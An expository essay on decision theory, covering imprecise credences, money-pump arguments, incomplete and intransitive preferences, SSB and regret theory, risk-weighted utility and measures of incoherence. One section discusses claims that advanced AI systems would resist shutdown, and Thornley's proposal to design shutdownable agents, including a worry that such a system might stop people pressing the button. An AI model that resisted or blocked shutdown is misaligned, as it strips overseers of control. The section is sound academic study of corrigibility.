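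Avoiding Dutch books is a modest achievement, however, because an agent can do it by turning down almost every bet. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, represents complete ignorance about a hypothesis by a probability "between 0 and 1". Someone this ignorant about the weather would never have to pay even a cent for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, or sell one for 99 cents. Martin's own case for imprecision is about reliability instead of betting. It relies on a 2019 theorem by Balch and colleagues that, for any method that turns data into a precise, continuous probability distribution, there are false hypotheses to which the method will usually assign a high probability.

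Duarte, who derives a set of probabilities and quantum states from incomplete preferences, declines to use sure loss as a standard of rationality. The standard assumes that agents can measure their options on a common scale, and someone who gives up completeness may deny this.

A small change to Bewley's rule makes preferences complete but lets them violate transitivity. Suppose the agent ranks one act at least as high as another when at least one prior favours it, instead of when all of them do. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) calls such preferences "justifiable". An agent whose credences in rain range from 0.4 to 0.6 is then indifferent between 50 cents and a bet that pays $1 if it rains, because some priors make the bet worth more than 50 cents and others make it worth less. They are also indifferent between the bet and 51 cents, yet they prefer 51 cents to 50.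 Bewley's agent keeps transitivity and leaves the bet unranked against both sums.

The small-improvement test cannot show which of these two descriptions is correct, because its conclusion depends on transitivity. Raleigh shows in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that someone who assumes completeness instead can use the same test to conclude that transitivity fails.

### Elga's two bets

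In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga objected that imprecise credences permit people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose the person with a credence of 0.4 to 0.6 in rain knows they will get two offers, one right after the other. The first is a $1 bet on rain for 45 cents, and the second is a $1 bet against rain for 45 cents. Buying both costs 90 cents and returns $1. But each bet is worth somewhere between −5 and 15 cents to them, so they may refuse the first and then the second.

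Someone with a single credence p in rain would never refuse both bets. The first bet is worth p − 0.45 dollars to them, and the second is worth 0.55 − p dollars. These values add up to 10 cents, so at least one of the bets is worth 5 cents or more. Elga concluded that rational credences are single numbers.

A person who refuses both bets still has everything they started with, so this is not a Dutch book. But they cannot dismiss the missed gain as something only other people would care about. The pair of bets is worth 10 cents under all their priors, so they would accept it if they were offered it as one package.

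One reply is that rationality applies to the two choices together. A person may refuse either bet but not both, so someone who has refused the first must buy the second. Elga objected that the first bet is no longer available by then. A stranger with the same credences and money who was never offered the first bet may refuse the second. The second bet is worth the same to both people, so it would be odd if only the one who had refused the first bet had to buy it.

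Susanna Rinard gave a different reply in 2015, based on a common account of vague words. As someone removes grains from a heap of sand, it definitely stops being a heap at some point, but no particular point is definitely the one where it stops. Similarly, refusing both bets is a mistake on every credence from 0.4 to 0.6, so it is definitely a mistake. But it is indeterminate which refusal is the mistaken one, because the first is a mistake if the credence is 0.6 and the second is a mistake if it is 0.4.

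This gives the right answer about the pair of bets without requiring a single credence. It is less helpful to someone who has refused the first bet and must now decide about the second. If their credence should be 0.6, refusing the first bet was a mistake, and they should refuse the second as well. The first reply does give them an answer, but only by letting a past offer affect a present choice. The same difficulty arises for preferences.

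### The money pump for completeness

Ruth Chang suggested a simple money pump for preferential gaps in 1997. Suppose the person with the egg also has $2, and that a few dollars either way would not make them prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg. An exploiter offers to swap the egg and the $2 for the album. If the person accepts, the exploiter offers to swap the album for the egg and $1. Neither swap goes against the person's preferences, but after making both, they have the egg and $1 when they could have kept the egg and $2.

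Their preferences allow this loss but don't force it. They could also refuse either swap without going against a preference. If they accept only the first, the exploiter has traded an album for an egg and $2, which may not be what the exploiter wanted. In the upfront pump for cyclic preferences, by contrast, the coffee drinker who reasons by backward induction must take the loss.

Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the first swap is irrational. He assumes that an irrational sequence of choices must include at least one irrational choice, unless the person's credences or preferences are irrational. Elga defended a similar principle. Given decision-tree separability, the second swap cannot be irrational, because the person ranks neither the album nor the egg with $1 above the other and can no longer get the egg with $2. So for someone who makes both swaps, the first must be irrational.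 Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person actually does later, so the first swap is irrational even for someone who would have kept the album.

Rabinowicz rejects the assumption about sequences. He describes the person as undecided between two complete rankings, one with the album at the top and one with it at the bottom. The first ranking supports giving up the egg and $2 for the album, and the second supports giving up the album for the egg and $1. Neither ranking supports doing both, because both rank the egg with $2 above the egg with $1. On this view, the sequence is irrational although neither swap is. Gustafsson answers that the person can act only at particular moments, and that the irrationality of a sequence gives them no guidance at any of those moments.

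If Gustafsson is right, people with gaps in their preferences should not give up an option for a later choice that could leave them with a worse version of it, unless they would prefer the other alternative when the time came. Someone who follows this rule refuses the first swap and keeps the egg and the $2. But the same rule leaves them vulnerable to a longer series of offers that ends as soon as they accept one.

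| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 and keep the egg | Egg and $1 | Offer 2 |
| 2. Pay $2 and keep the egg | Egg | Offer 3 |
| 3. Swap everything for the album and $1 | Album and $1 | Offer 4 |
| 4. Swap everything for the album | Album | Egg and $2 |

The person might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third could therefore leave them with the album alone, which is worse than the album and $1, and could not lead to anything they prefer to the album and $1, so they would accept it. The second offer then amounts to a choice between the egg alone and the album with $1, and again they might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer could leave them with the egg alone, which is worse than the egg and $1, and could not lead to anything better than the egg and $1. They therefore accept it and pay a dollar to keep an egg they could have kept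 for free.

This pump forces the loss only on someone who follows the precautionary rule. The person could refuse all four offers and keep the egg and $2 without any refusal going against their preferences. The rule requires them to pay a dollar now because they might make a pointless swap later, even though whether they make it is up to them.

Gustafsson also has to assume that gaps are symmetrical, meaning that if a gap survives a small loss on one side, it also survives a small loss on the other. A possible exception is the gap between existing and never existing, since it is hard to think of a slightly worse version of never existing. He sets such cases aside because nobody can face that choice about themselves.

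### Omohundro's claim and Thornley's policy

The dispute over completeness bears on a claim about artificial intelligence that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in 2007. He argued that self-improving AI systems would come to maximise expected utility, because any other preferences would leave them open to exploitation. He presented this as a way of deriving von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Later writers inferred that sufficiently advanced systems would gather resources and resist attempts to shut them down.

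The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that no theorem establishes Omohundro's claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern exploitation, and the Dutch book theorem restricts only credences. Omohundro's derivation rules out cycles and then treats the result as a complete ranking, but preferences can be free of cycles and still leave some options unranked. Defenders of the claim therefore need a money pump that exploits incomplete preferences, and Thornley thinks an agent can avoid all such pumps by never choosing an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down.

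The person who has swapped the egg and $2 for the album will then refuse to swap the album for the egg and $1. They do not prefer the egg and $1 to the album, so refusing does not go against their preferences. The coffee drinker who resolutely keeps one lump of sugar, however, has to turn down a cup they prefer.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against a strict preference. Suppose an agent can either take X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. The policy would conflict with a strict preference only if it ruled out one of the later options, say Y, while the agent preferred Y to Z. But it rules out Y only if the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, the agent then prefers X to Z as well. An agent who looks ahead would therefore take X at the start and never face the choice between Y and Z.

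The same reasoning covers longer series of choices. Any finite set of possible outcomes contains at least one to which the agent prefers no other, because otherwise their strict preferences would run in a circle. The agent can aim for such an outcome. Each choice along the way removes some alternatives and adds none, so nothing they prefer to it becomes available later, and they finish without having turned down anything they prefer to it.

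The argument assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which offers will come, and can predict their own later choices. Thornley defends the last two assumptions by pointing out that when an agent without this knowledge or foresight loses money, their preferences need not be the cause. The agent must also remember what they have turned down, and the simple version of the proof leaves out chance events.

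Petersen relaxes some of these conditions in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Among the plans that are acceptable now, Petersen's agent chooses any that was not worse than another of them earlier on. Petersen proves that this agent never pursues a plan worse than another available one, even when chance events intervene. The proofs assume not full transitivity but only that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. This is exactly the condition under which someone could fill in all the gaps to get a complete and transitive ranking.

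Thornley's policy conflicts with decision-tree separability, because whether the person takes the egg and $1 depends on an option that is no longer available. But Gustafsson's main complaint against resolute choosers, that they act against their own preferences, does not apply here, because the person does not rank the album against the egg with $1. They still have to choose somehow, and a rule that uses the past is no more arbitrary than tossing a coin, and it protects them from loss.

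Gustafsson could accept that the rule is permissible but deny that rationality requires it. Someone with gaps in their preferences could then lose a dollar without making an irrational choice at the last step, which may help his argument that rational preferences are complete. But this gives little support to Omohundro's claim, because that claim is a prediction about what advanced systems will be like. If they can avoid losses by following such a rule, the threat of losses gives us little reason to expect their preferences to be complete.

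An agent's preferences may be complete for reasons other than pressure to avoid exploitation. Wang notes that the planning software in a self-driving car usually combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single weighted score and picks the path that scores best. Any two paths are then ranked or exactly tied, although nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement. The ranking is complete because the engineers chose to use a single score.

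### Acting as if preferences were complete

John Wentworth defended incomplete preferences with the example of an agent that will not trade an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell withdrew the defence and argued that incomplete preferences lead agents to choose worse plans than they could have.

Agents that trade only when they prefer the offer to what they have can miss out. Suppose someone has the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg and $1. They refuse the first swap because they do not prefer the album, so they never get the extra dollar. The missed gain resembles the one in Elga's two bets. Thornley replied in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only this short-sighted rule. Someone who looks ahead can accept the first swap, and may then either keep the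 album or take the egg and $1.

Other critics accept that agents can avoid losses in this way but think that they behave as if their preferences had no gaps. A person who has given up the egg and $2 for the album will choose the album over the egg and $1, just like someone who prefers it. If they follow the policy all their life, each option they turn down rules out every worse one, so more of their choices become predictable.

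Whether this amounts to having complete preferences depends partly on what a preference is. If a preference is only a reliable pattern of choice, adopting the policy creates a new one. If it also involves, for example, taking every chance to make the album more likely and the egg with $1 less likely, the policy need not create one.

Choices made on separate occasions can also reveal a gap. We can always match one series of choices with a complete ranking that puts the final outcome at the top. But suppose the same person sometimes takes the album and sometimes takes the egg with $1. If their preferences were complete and stable, they would have to be indifferent between the two, so they would always choose the egg with $2 over the album. If they still sometimes take the album over the egg with $2, they have a gap. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay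 against water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

Wentworth replied that this only moves the completion to the start, when the agent chooses a plan. He also suggested that there might be gains from trade between an agent's different utility functions, though he had not worked out the mathematics. In a simple case, two utility functions represent someone's preferences, and a coin toss determines which of two offers they get.

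| Plan | Heads: first function, second function | Tails: first function, second function | Expected gain on each function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Accept either offer | +3, −1 | −1, +3 | +1 |

The two functions rank each offer differently against refusing it, so each offer, taken alone, is unranked against refusal. But before the toss, a plan to accept whichever offer comes ranks higher than refusing on both functions. If the person can randomise between plans, any plan that no other plan beats maximises some weighted sum of the two functions. So a person who never gives up a gain acts throughout that plan like someone who maximises expected utility.

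This is the strongest reason to think that gaps disappear from behaviour, but they remain in the person's preferences. Those preferences do not fix the weights, so the person may use different ones when another series of choices comes as a surprise. Someone who foresaw every choice in their life and planned for all of them at once would never face such a surprise. The more an agent can foresee, the more its conduct will look like that of an agent with complete preferences, even if it could have followed a different plan.

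Petersen also considers agents that discover new choices as they go along. If the new choices involve only outcomes that were already available, no gap has to close. If new outcomes appear, some gaps may close, but an agent can still choose freely among outcomes that are unranked against one another and that no other outcome beats. A stronger result puts a lower limit on how many such outcomes remain. It assumes that outcomes fall into separate classes, with every pair ranked within a class and no pair ranked across classes. The most familiar kinds of gap do not meet this assumption, so the limit does not apply to them. The egg with a million dollars is presumably better than the album, even though the egg alone is unranked against it. In Aumann's example, tea is better than both the cocoa and the lottery, which the person cannot rank against each other.

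Thornley wants to use gaps to design AI systems that will let people shut them down. Such a system would rank outcomes that involve shutdown at the same time, but would have gaps between outcomes that involve shutdown at different times. It would therefore have no reason to spend resources on pressing the shutdown button or protecting it. Wentworth worries that a system which has settled on a plan where the button stays unpressed might stop anyone from pressing it. He argues that whether people can shut the system down depends on its behaviour, not on which plans it would have found acceptable at the start. Petersen replied that the gaps are only one part of Thornley's proposal and that further requirements are meant to prevent such interference, but had not yet worked out how a system that met all of them would behave.

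## What remains without transitivity or independence

Bewley's agent gives up completeness and keeps transitivity. An agent with justifiable preferences does the reverse, because they rank one option at least as high as another whenever at least one of their priors supports that ranking. Lehrer and Teper (2011) give axioms for such preferences in *Justifiable preferences*.

### When one prior is enough

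Suppose a person's priors give rain every probability from 0.3 to 0.7, and the person values every dollar equally. A bet pays $1 if it rains. On the highest prior the bet is worth 70 cents, so they rank it at least as high as a sure 60 cents. On the lowest prior it is worth 30 cents, so they rank a sure 40 cents at least as high as the bet. But they still prefer 60 cents to 40:

40 cents ≽ bet ≽ 60 cents, but 60 cents ≻ 40 cents.

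Transitivity would require 40 cents to be at least as good as 60, so these preferences violate it.

Strict preference remains transitive, however. The person strictly prefers X to Y only if every prior gives X the higher expected utility. If every prior puts X above Y and Y above Z, then every prior puts X above Z.

The person's strict preferences therefore cannot form a cycle, so the upfront money pump does not work. Small charges created a cycle for the coffee drinker who cares only about taste, but they do not create one here because they do not break this person's ties. An exploiter could still offer to sell the person the bet for 60 cents and then buy it back for 40 cents. Like the owner of the Fabergé egg, the person may accept both trades, but could refuse either one without going against a strict preference.

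The person has a definite ranking of sure sums and of any options on which the priors agree. Like Bewley's agent with the same priors, they will choose the bet over 20 cents, and 80 cents over the bet. But they have no definite ranking of the bet against sums from 30 to 70 cents.

### Several sets of priors

Lehrer and Teper also introduced a more general model, in which a person has several sets of priors and ranks X at least as high as Y if every prior in at least one set supports this. Suppose someone takes one set from each of two football pundits. Both pundits put the chance of a home win anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, but the first puts the chance of a draw at exactly 0.2 and the second at exactly 0.4. Neither set settles whether a $1 bet on a home win is worth more or less than 40 cents, so the person leaves the two unranked, which violates completeness. The person ranks 20 cents at least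 as high as a $1 bet on a draw, based on the first pundit's opinions, and ranks that bet at least as high as 40 cents, based on the second's. This violates transitivity, because the person doesn't rank 20 cents at least as high as 40 cents.

In symbols, let EUₚ(X) be the expected utility of X on prior p. Then

X ≽ Y if and only if max over sets P of [min over p in P of (EUₚ(X) − EUₚ(Y))] ≥ 0.

Nakamura and Yanagita, in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, call these generalised Bewley preferences. A person has them exactly when the following axioms hold:

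1. The person strictly prefers something to something else.
2. Every option is at least as good as itself.
3. The person can compare any two lotteries whose probabilities are known.
4. If X ≽ Y, this remains true when X gets better in every state or Y gets worse in every state.
5. Continuity holds.
6. Independence holds.

These axioms still imply that the person maximises expected utility whenever the probabilities are known, so only uncertainty about the world can produce a gap or an inconsistency.

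Nakamura and Yanagita ask what happens when such a person's preferences regain some of the missing order. Besides completeness, they consider a weak form of transitivity that applies when two sure things are compared through a third option. If a sure x is at least as good as some act, and the act is at least as good as a sure y, then x must be at least as good as y. The person who ranks 40 cents at least as high as a bet, and the bet at least as high as 60 cents, violates even this weak condition.

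The results use two tests for ranking X at least as high as Y. X passes the unanimity test if every prior in at least one set favours it, and the support test if every set contains at least one prior that favours it. If the person's preferences are complete, they take a form in which passing either test is enough. If they are weakly transitive, they take a form in which X must pass both. If they satisfy both axioms, the person averages the margins by which X passes or fails the two tests, and ranks X at least as high as Y if the average is not negative.

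The table shows how this works for a $1 bet on rain when two forecasters each give a range of probabilities.

| Forecasters' ranges | How the bet compares with sure sums | Completeness | Weak transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.6 and 0.4–0.8 | Unranked against sums between 40 and 60 cents | Fails | Holds |
| 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8 | Ties with every sum from 40 to 60 cents | Holds | Fails |
| 0.2–0.5 and 0.5–0.8 | Ties with 50 cents only | Holds | Holds |

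When the ranges overlap, some prices fall inside both, and neither forecaster can settle the matter. When they are far apart, the forecasters support opposite conclusions. In the last row the ranges just touch, and the person acts like someone with a single credence of 0.5. Nakamura and Yanagita prove that with only two states, anyone who satisfies both axioms is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

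With three states, the two axioms allow even a strict cycle. Suppose three pundits each give a probability of 0.8 to a different result and 0.1 to each of the others, and a person ranks any two tickets the way at least two of the pundits do. The ranking can then contain such a cycle. The person's preferences are generalised Bewley preferences in which each pair of pundits supplies one set of priors.

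| Ticket | Home win | Draw | Away win | Value to the pundit who expects a home win | Value to the pundit who expects a draw | Value to the pundit who expects an away win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $20 | $10 | $27 | $20 | $13 |
| B | $20 | $10 | $30 | $20 | $13 | $27 |
| C | $10 | $30 | $20 | $13 | $27 | $20 |

Two pundits value A above B, two value B above C, and two value C above A, so the person's preferences run in a circle. Yet each ticket ties with exactly one sure sum, $20, the middle of its three valuations. The person has a definite price for every ticket, but we can't tell from these prices which ticket the person prefers.

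### A utility for each pair of options

In 1785 Condorcet described cycles like this one in majority voting. Fishburn's *Nontransitive Preferences* gives a case in which one person chooses by a majority of their own criteria. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Each partner beat one rival on two of the three attributes, and 17 students had cyclic preferences that followed this pattern.

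Fishburn thought that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that express their true feelings, and he wanted a theory that could represent those preferences. A utility function that assigns one number to each option cannot represent a cycle, because numbers have a transitive order. His theory instead assigns a number φ(x, y) to each pair of options. The number is positive if the person prefers x, negative if they prefer y, and zero if they are indifferent.

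*Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022) illustrates this kind of comparison with Fred, who is choosing between pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 and saltimbocca for $6. A $2 difference hardly matters to him, but a $4 difference does.

| Comparison | Advantage in taste | Advantage in price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
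| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred prefers spaghetti to pizza, saltimbocca to spaghetti, and pizza to saltimbocca. Baumann thinks Fred is not irrational, because the cycle comes from two ordinary features of choice: he cares about more than one thing, and his concern about a price difference does not grow in proportion to its size. Baumann would call a cycle irrational if Fred cared only about taste. A defender of money pumps will still object that Fred can be made to pay more for a lunch than he had to. This objection is more specific than the charge that he violates transitivity.

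Fishburn extends the comparison to lotteries by averaging over the possible pairs of outcomes:

φ(p, q) = Σ p(a) · q(b) · φ(a, b),

where the sum runs over all outcomes a of lottery p and b of lottery q. The function is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(y, x) is always −φ(x, y), and bilinear, meaning that it averages in this way on both sides. The theory is therefore known as SSB utility. If φ(a, b) is simply u(a) − u(b) for some utility function u, it becomes expected utility theory.

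*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) shows that SSB utility needs only three axioms. The first is continuity, meaning that a strict preference survives small enough changes to either lottery. The second is convexity, which implies that someone who prefers each of two lotteries to a third also prefers any mixture of the two to it. The third is a technical symmetry condition on ties, which Fishburn was unsure whether to regard as a convention or an experimentally testable claim. Adding transitivity and independence yields expected utility. The theory also counts any pair without a strict preference as a tie, so it excludes preferential gaps.

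Some of these preferences are cyclic among lotteries even though the outcomes have a clear order. Suppose there are four prizes, and someone prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better prize. Lottery P gives the third prize for certain. Q gives the first prize with probability 2/5 and the fourth otherwise. R gives the second prize with probability 3/5 and the fourth otherwise. P does better than Q with probability 3/5, and R does better than P with probability 3/5. Q does better than R with probability 10/25 and worse with probability 9/25. So the person prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P.

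### The best lottery in a cycle

In rock-paper-scissors every move loses to another, but a player who picks at random with equal chances cannot be beaten on average. Similarly, if the coffee drinker's three preferences are equally strong, with φ(A, B) = φ(B, C) = φ(C, A) = 1, they do not prefer any single cup to a lottery that gives an equal chance of each. The table compares this lottery with each cup for certain.

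| The lottery against | If it yields A | If it yields B | If it yields C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery ties with every cup and therefore with every other lottery over the cups, so the drinker prefers none of these options to it.

An unbeaten lottery exists for any finite set of options, even if the preferences among them are cyclic. Suppose two players each pick an option and receive the value of φ for their own option against the other's. One player's gain is the other's loss, and both have the same options, so von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some lottery over the options never loses on average, whatever the other player picks. In a cycle of three options, this unbeaten lottery gives each option a chance proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. Fred has no best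 lunch, but he has an unbeaten lottery, which gives him about a 37.5% chance of pizza, a 37.5% chance of saltimbocca and a 25% chance of spaghetti.

Brandl and Brandt use this result to answer the money-pump argument. In their view, the exploiter succeeds only by splitting the options into separate offers. Someone who could choose from all the lotteries at once would pick the unbeaten one and would not want to exchange it. This protects Fred only until the draw. If he gets pizza, he will prefer spaghetti again, and an exploiter can start the money pump from there.

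An unbeaten lottery is also weaker than a best option in expected utility theory, which is strictly better than every option that isn't also best. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026) show in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* that this difference matters when people share objects by lottery. If everyone maximises expected utility, there is always an assignment of chances that is envy-free and efficient, meaning that no other assignment is better for someone and at least as good for everyone. The paper describes three people with SSB preferences for whom no such assignment exists. One of them prefers b to a and a to c but is indifferent between b and c, so an even chance of b or c ties with every lottery. Becker and colleagues also prove that for any continuous and convex preferences, even intransitive ones, there is an envy-free assignment that can't be changed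 to make everyone strictly better off.

### Regret

Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, also assigns utilities to pairs, but compares what two acts would yield in the same state of the world. If π(s) is the person's credence in state s, they prefer act f to act g when

Σ π(s) · φ(f(s), g(s)) > 0.

Fishburn gives an example with four equally likely states.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
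|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| 2 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| 4 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Each act gives the same chances of the same prizes, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between them. But act 1 pays $1,000 more than act 2 in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth. Let an advantage of $1,000 count for 1. If an advantage of $3,000 counts for only 2, the person prefers act 1 to act 2, because (3 − 2)/4 is positive. For the same reason they prefer 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1. If missing out on $3,000 would cause such severe regret that the advantage counts for 5, the cycle runs the other way. The acts tie only if it counts for exactly 3.

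*A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle 1987) gives axioms for a model of this form in which the outcomes are themselves lotteries. *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) obtains a similar result by weakening the ordering axiom in Savage's system and adding one of his dominance principles as a separate axiom. In the 1989 model, the person's preferences determine a single probability for each event and determine φ up to a choice of unit. So someone with cyclic preferences among acts may still have precise, coherent credences and a definite strength of preference between any two acts, even though they have no ranking of all the acts from best to worst.

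### Rankings that come from choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel wanted to judge what makes people better off without assuming that they have coherent preferences. Their *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) therefore defines a relation using choices alone, where x P* y means that the person never chooses y when x is available.

This relation cannot form a cycle if the person chooses something from every finite menu. Suppose that x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃, and so on up to xₙ P* x₁, and that the person faces a menu of exactly these n options. For each option, the menu also contains the one just before it in the cycle, and by definition the person never chooses an option when the one before it is available. So they cannot choose anything from this menu, which contradicts the assumption.

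Davidson's house-hunter takes the large house when all three are available, and this choice breaks the cycle in P*. Large P* medium, because the house-hunter never chooses the medium house when the large one is available, and medium P* small for the same reason. P* does not rank the small and large houses, because the house-hunter takes the small one when only those two are on offer and the large one when all three are. Savage thought that at least one of three cyclic preferences is not really a preference, and the choice from all three houses gives a reason to discount the preference for the small house over the large one. Without that choice, the proof fails and P* is cyclic, like the choices between pairs.

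P* avoids cycles because its condition for ranking one option above another is very strict. A single choice of y when x is available rules out x P* y. If the house-hunter chose a different house from the full list on each of three visits, P* would not rank any of the houses. The relation is nearly empty when, for almost every pair of options, the person sometimes chooses each when the other is available. This can easily happen if their choices depend on the order of the options, the time of day or a number someone has just mentioned. But even a coffee drinker who picks among the three cups at random may always choose hot chocolate when it is available and never choose tap water when there is coffee. P* then ranks hot chocolate above the coffees and the coffees above water.

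Bernheim and Rangel prove that no relation can rank more pairs than P* without sometimes implying that a person chose the wrong option. A fuller ranking therefore requires disregarding some choices. They suggest disregarding those that people make while misperceiving their options, as when American visitors to Britain look the wrong way and step into traffic. This is a sensible way to treat mistakes, but it would not complete the house-hunter's ranking, because the house-hunter understands all the options.

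### Giving up independence alone

A person who violates only independence can still have a complete and transitive ranking. The best-known examples are the Allais preferences. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed describes them using a number drawn at random from 1 to 100.

| Option | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
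| Gamble | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people choose the sure million from the first two options and the 10% chance of $5 million from the last two. The first two options differ only on the numbers from 1 to 11, and on those numbers they offer the same choice as the last two.

No utility function fits both preferences. If the sure million has a higher expected utility than the gamble, then subtracting 0.89 · u($1 million) from both sides leaves

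0.11 · u($1 million) > 0.10 · u($5 million) + 0.01 · u($0).

If the 10% chance of $5 million has a higher expected utility than the 11% chance of $1 million, subtracting 0.89 · u($0) from both sides gives the same inequality in reverse.

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that expected utility theory treats two different reasons for avoiding risk as one. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, so she prefers $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to explain both choices by supposing that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last.

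Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this explanation has strange consequences. Suppose someone would refuse a coin toss that loses them $100 or wins them $110, however rich they are. If they maximise expected utility and extra money never becomes more valuable to them as they get richer, they must also refuse a coin toss that might lose them $1,000, no matter how much they could win, which hardly anyone would do.

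Buchak's theory adds a risk function, r, which determines how much weight a person gives to the chance of doing better. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one,

risk-weighted utility = u(worse) + r(p) · [u(better) − u(worse)].

When a gamble has more than two outcomes, the theory weights each step up in value from the worst outcome by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains, the theory reduces to expected utility if r(p) = p, while a function like r(p) = √p describes someone who seeks risk. If Bob's risk function is r(p) = p², he values the coin toss at only 0.25 × $100, or $25, even though every dollar is worth the same to him.

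The same function can produce the Allais preferences. Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. The sure million is worth 1. The gamble gives a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1, or about 0.99. The 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1, or about 0.012. Expected utility would favour the chance of $5 million in both choices.

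Because every gamble has a number, these preferences are complete and transitive. The person can rank any two options and always has a best option in a finite menu, but is still open to the money pump against violations of independence. Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) answers critics who question how the theory handles the Allais preferences and Dutch books.

The person can no longer value one part of a gamble separately from the rest. The difference between $0 and $1 million on the number 1 matters a great deal if the numbers from 12 to 100 pay $1 million, and much less if they pay nothing. The ranking can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose that having $1 million is equally likely to lead to a life of utility 0.5 or 1.5, and having $5 million to a life of utility 1.5 or 2.5. The average utilities are still 1 and 2, so an expected-utility maximiser's ranking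 does not change. But with r(p) = p², the sure million is now worth 0.5 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.75, while the gamble is worth 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.545² × 1 + 0.05² × 1, or about 0.79. The person now prefers the gamble, so they no longer have one of the Allais preferences. To apply the theory properly, they would have to consider everything they care about that might follow from the prize.

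## How incoherence is measured and how much is found

The football fan with betting quotients of 0.3 for a draw, 0.4 for a home win and 0.6 for "a draw or a home win" loses 10 cents on three $1 bets and $10,000 on three $100,000 bets. Another fan, whose quotient for "a draw or a home win" is 0.69, is much closer to the coherent value of 0.7, but a bookie can win just as much from this fan by making the stakes ten times larger. The Dutch book theorem only sorts people into coherent and incoherent. To measure how incoherent someone is, we have to compare the loss with the size of the bets.

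### Guaranteed loss per dollar staked

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed measures of this kind around 2000. They divided the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets and considered several ways of defining that size. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the total stake. Their measure is the largest profit that a bookie can guarantee when the stakes add up to at most $1:

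L(q) = max over stakes b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [min over worlds w of Σ bᵢ(vᵢ(w) − qᵢ)].

As before, qᵢ is the agent's quotient for proposition i and vᵢ(w) is its truth value, 1 or 0, in world w. The bookie's stake bᵢ is negative when the bookie sells the bet. Three $1 bets against the first fan guarantee the bookie 10 cents on a total stake of $3, or about 3.3 cents per dollar.

The guaranteed profit per dollar also measures how far the fan's quotients are from coherence. The distance between two sets of quotients is the largest difference between them on any one proposition. The coherent quotients nearest to the fan's are about 0.267, 0.367 and 0.633, each about 0.033 away. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the guaranteed profit per dollar always equals the distance to the nearest coherent quotients.

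The bookie's guaranteed profit per dollar staked cannot exceed the distance between the agent's quotients and the nearest coherent ones. Suppose some coherent quotients are within d of the agent's on every proposition. Any set of bets priced at the coherent quotients has an expected profit of zero under the matching probability distribution. Using the agent's quotients instead changes each price by at most d, which changes the expected profit by at most d per dollar staked. A guaranteed profit can't be higher than the expected profit, so the bookie can guarantee at most d per dollar staked.

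The bookie can also reach this limit. This can be shown with a game in which the bookie chooses the stakes, an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the worlds, and the bookie receives the expected profit. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the bookie can guarantee as much by choosing first as by choosing second. A bookie who chooses second puts the whole dollar on the proposition where the opponent's probability differs most from the agent's quotient, and earns that difference. The opponent therefore chooses the distribution that makes the largest difference as small as possible, and this minimum is the distance from the agent's quotients to the nearest coherent ones.

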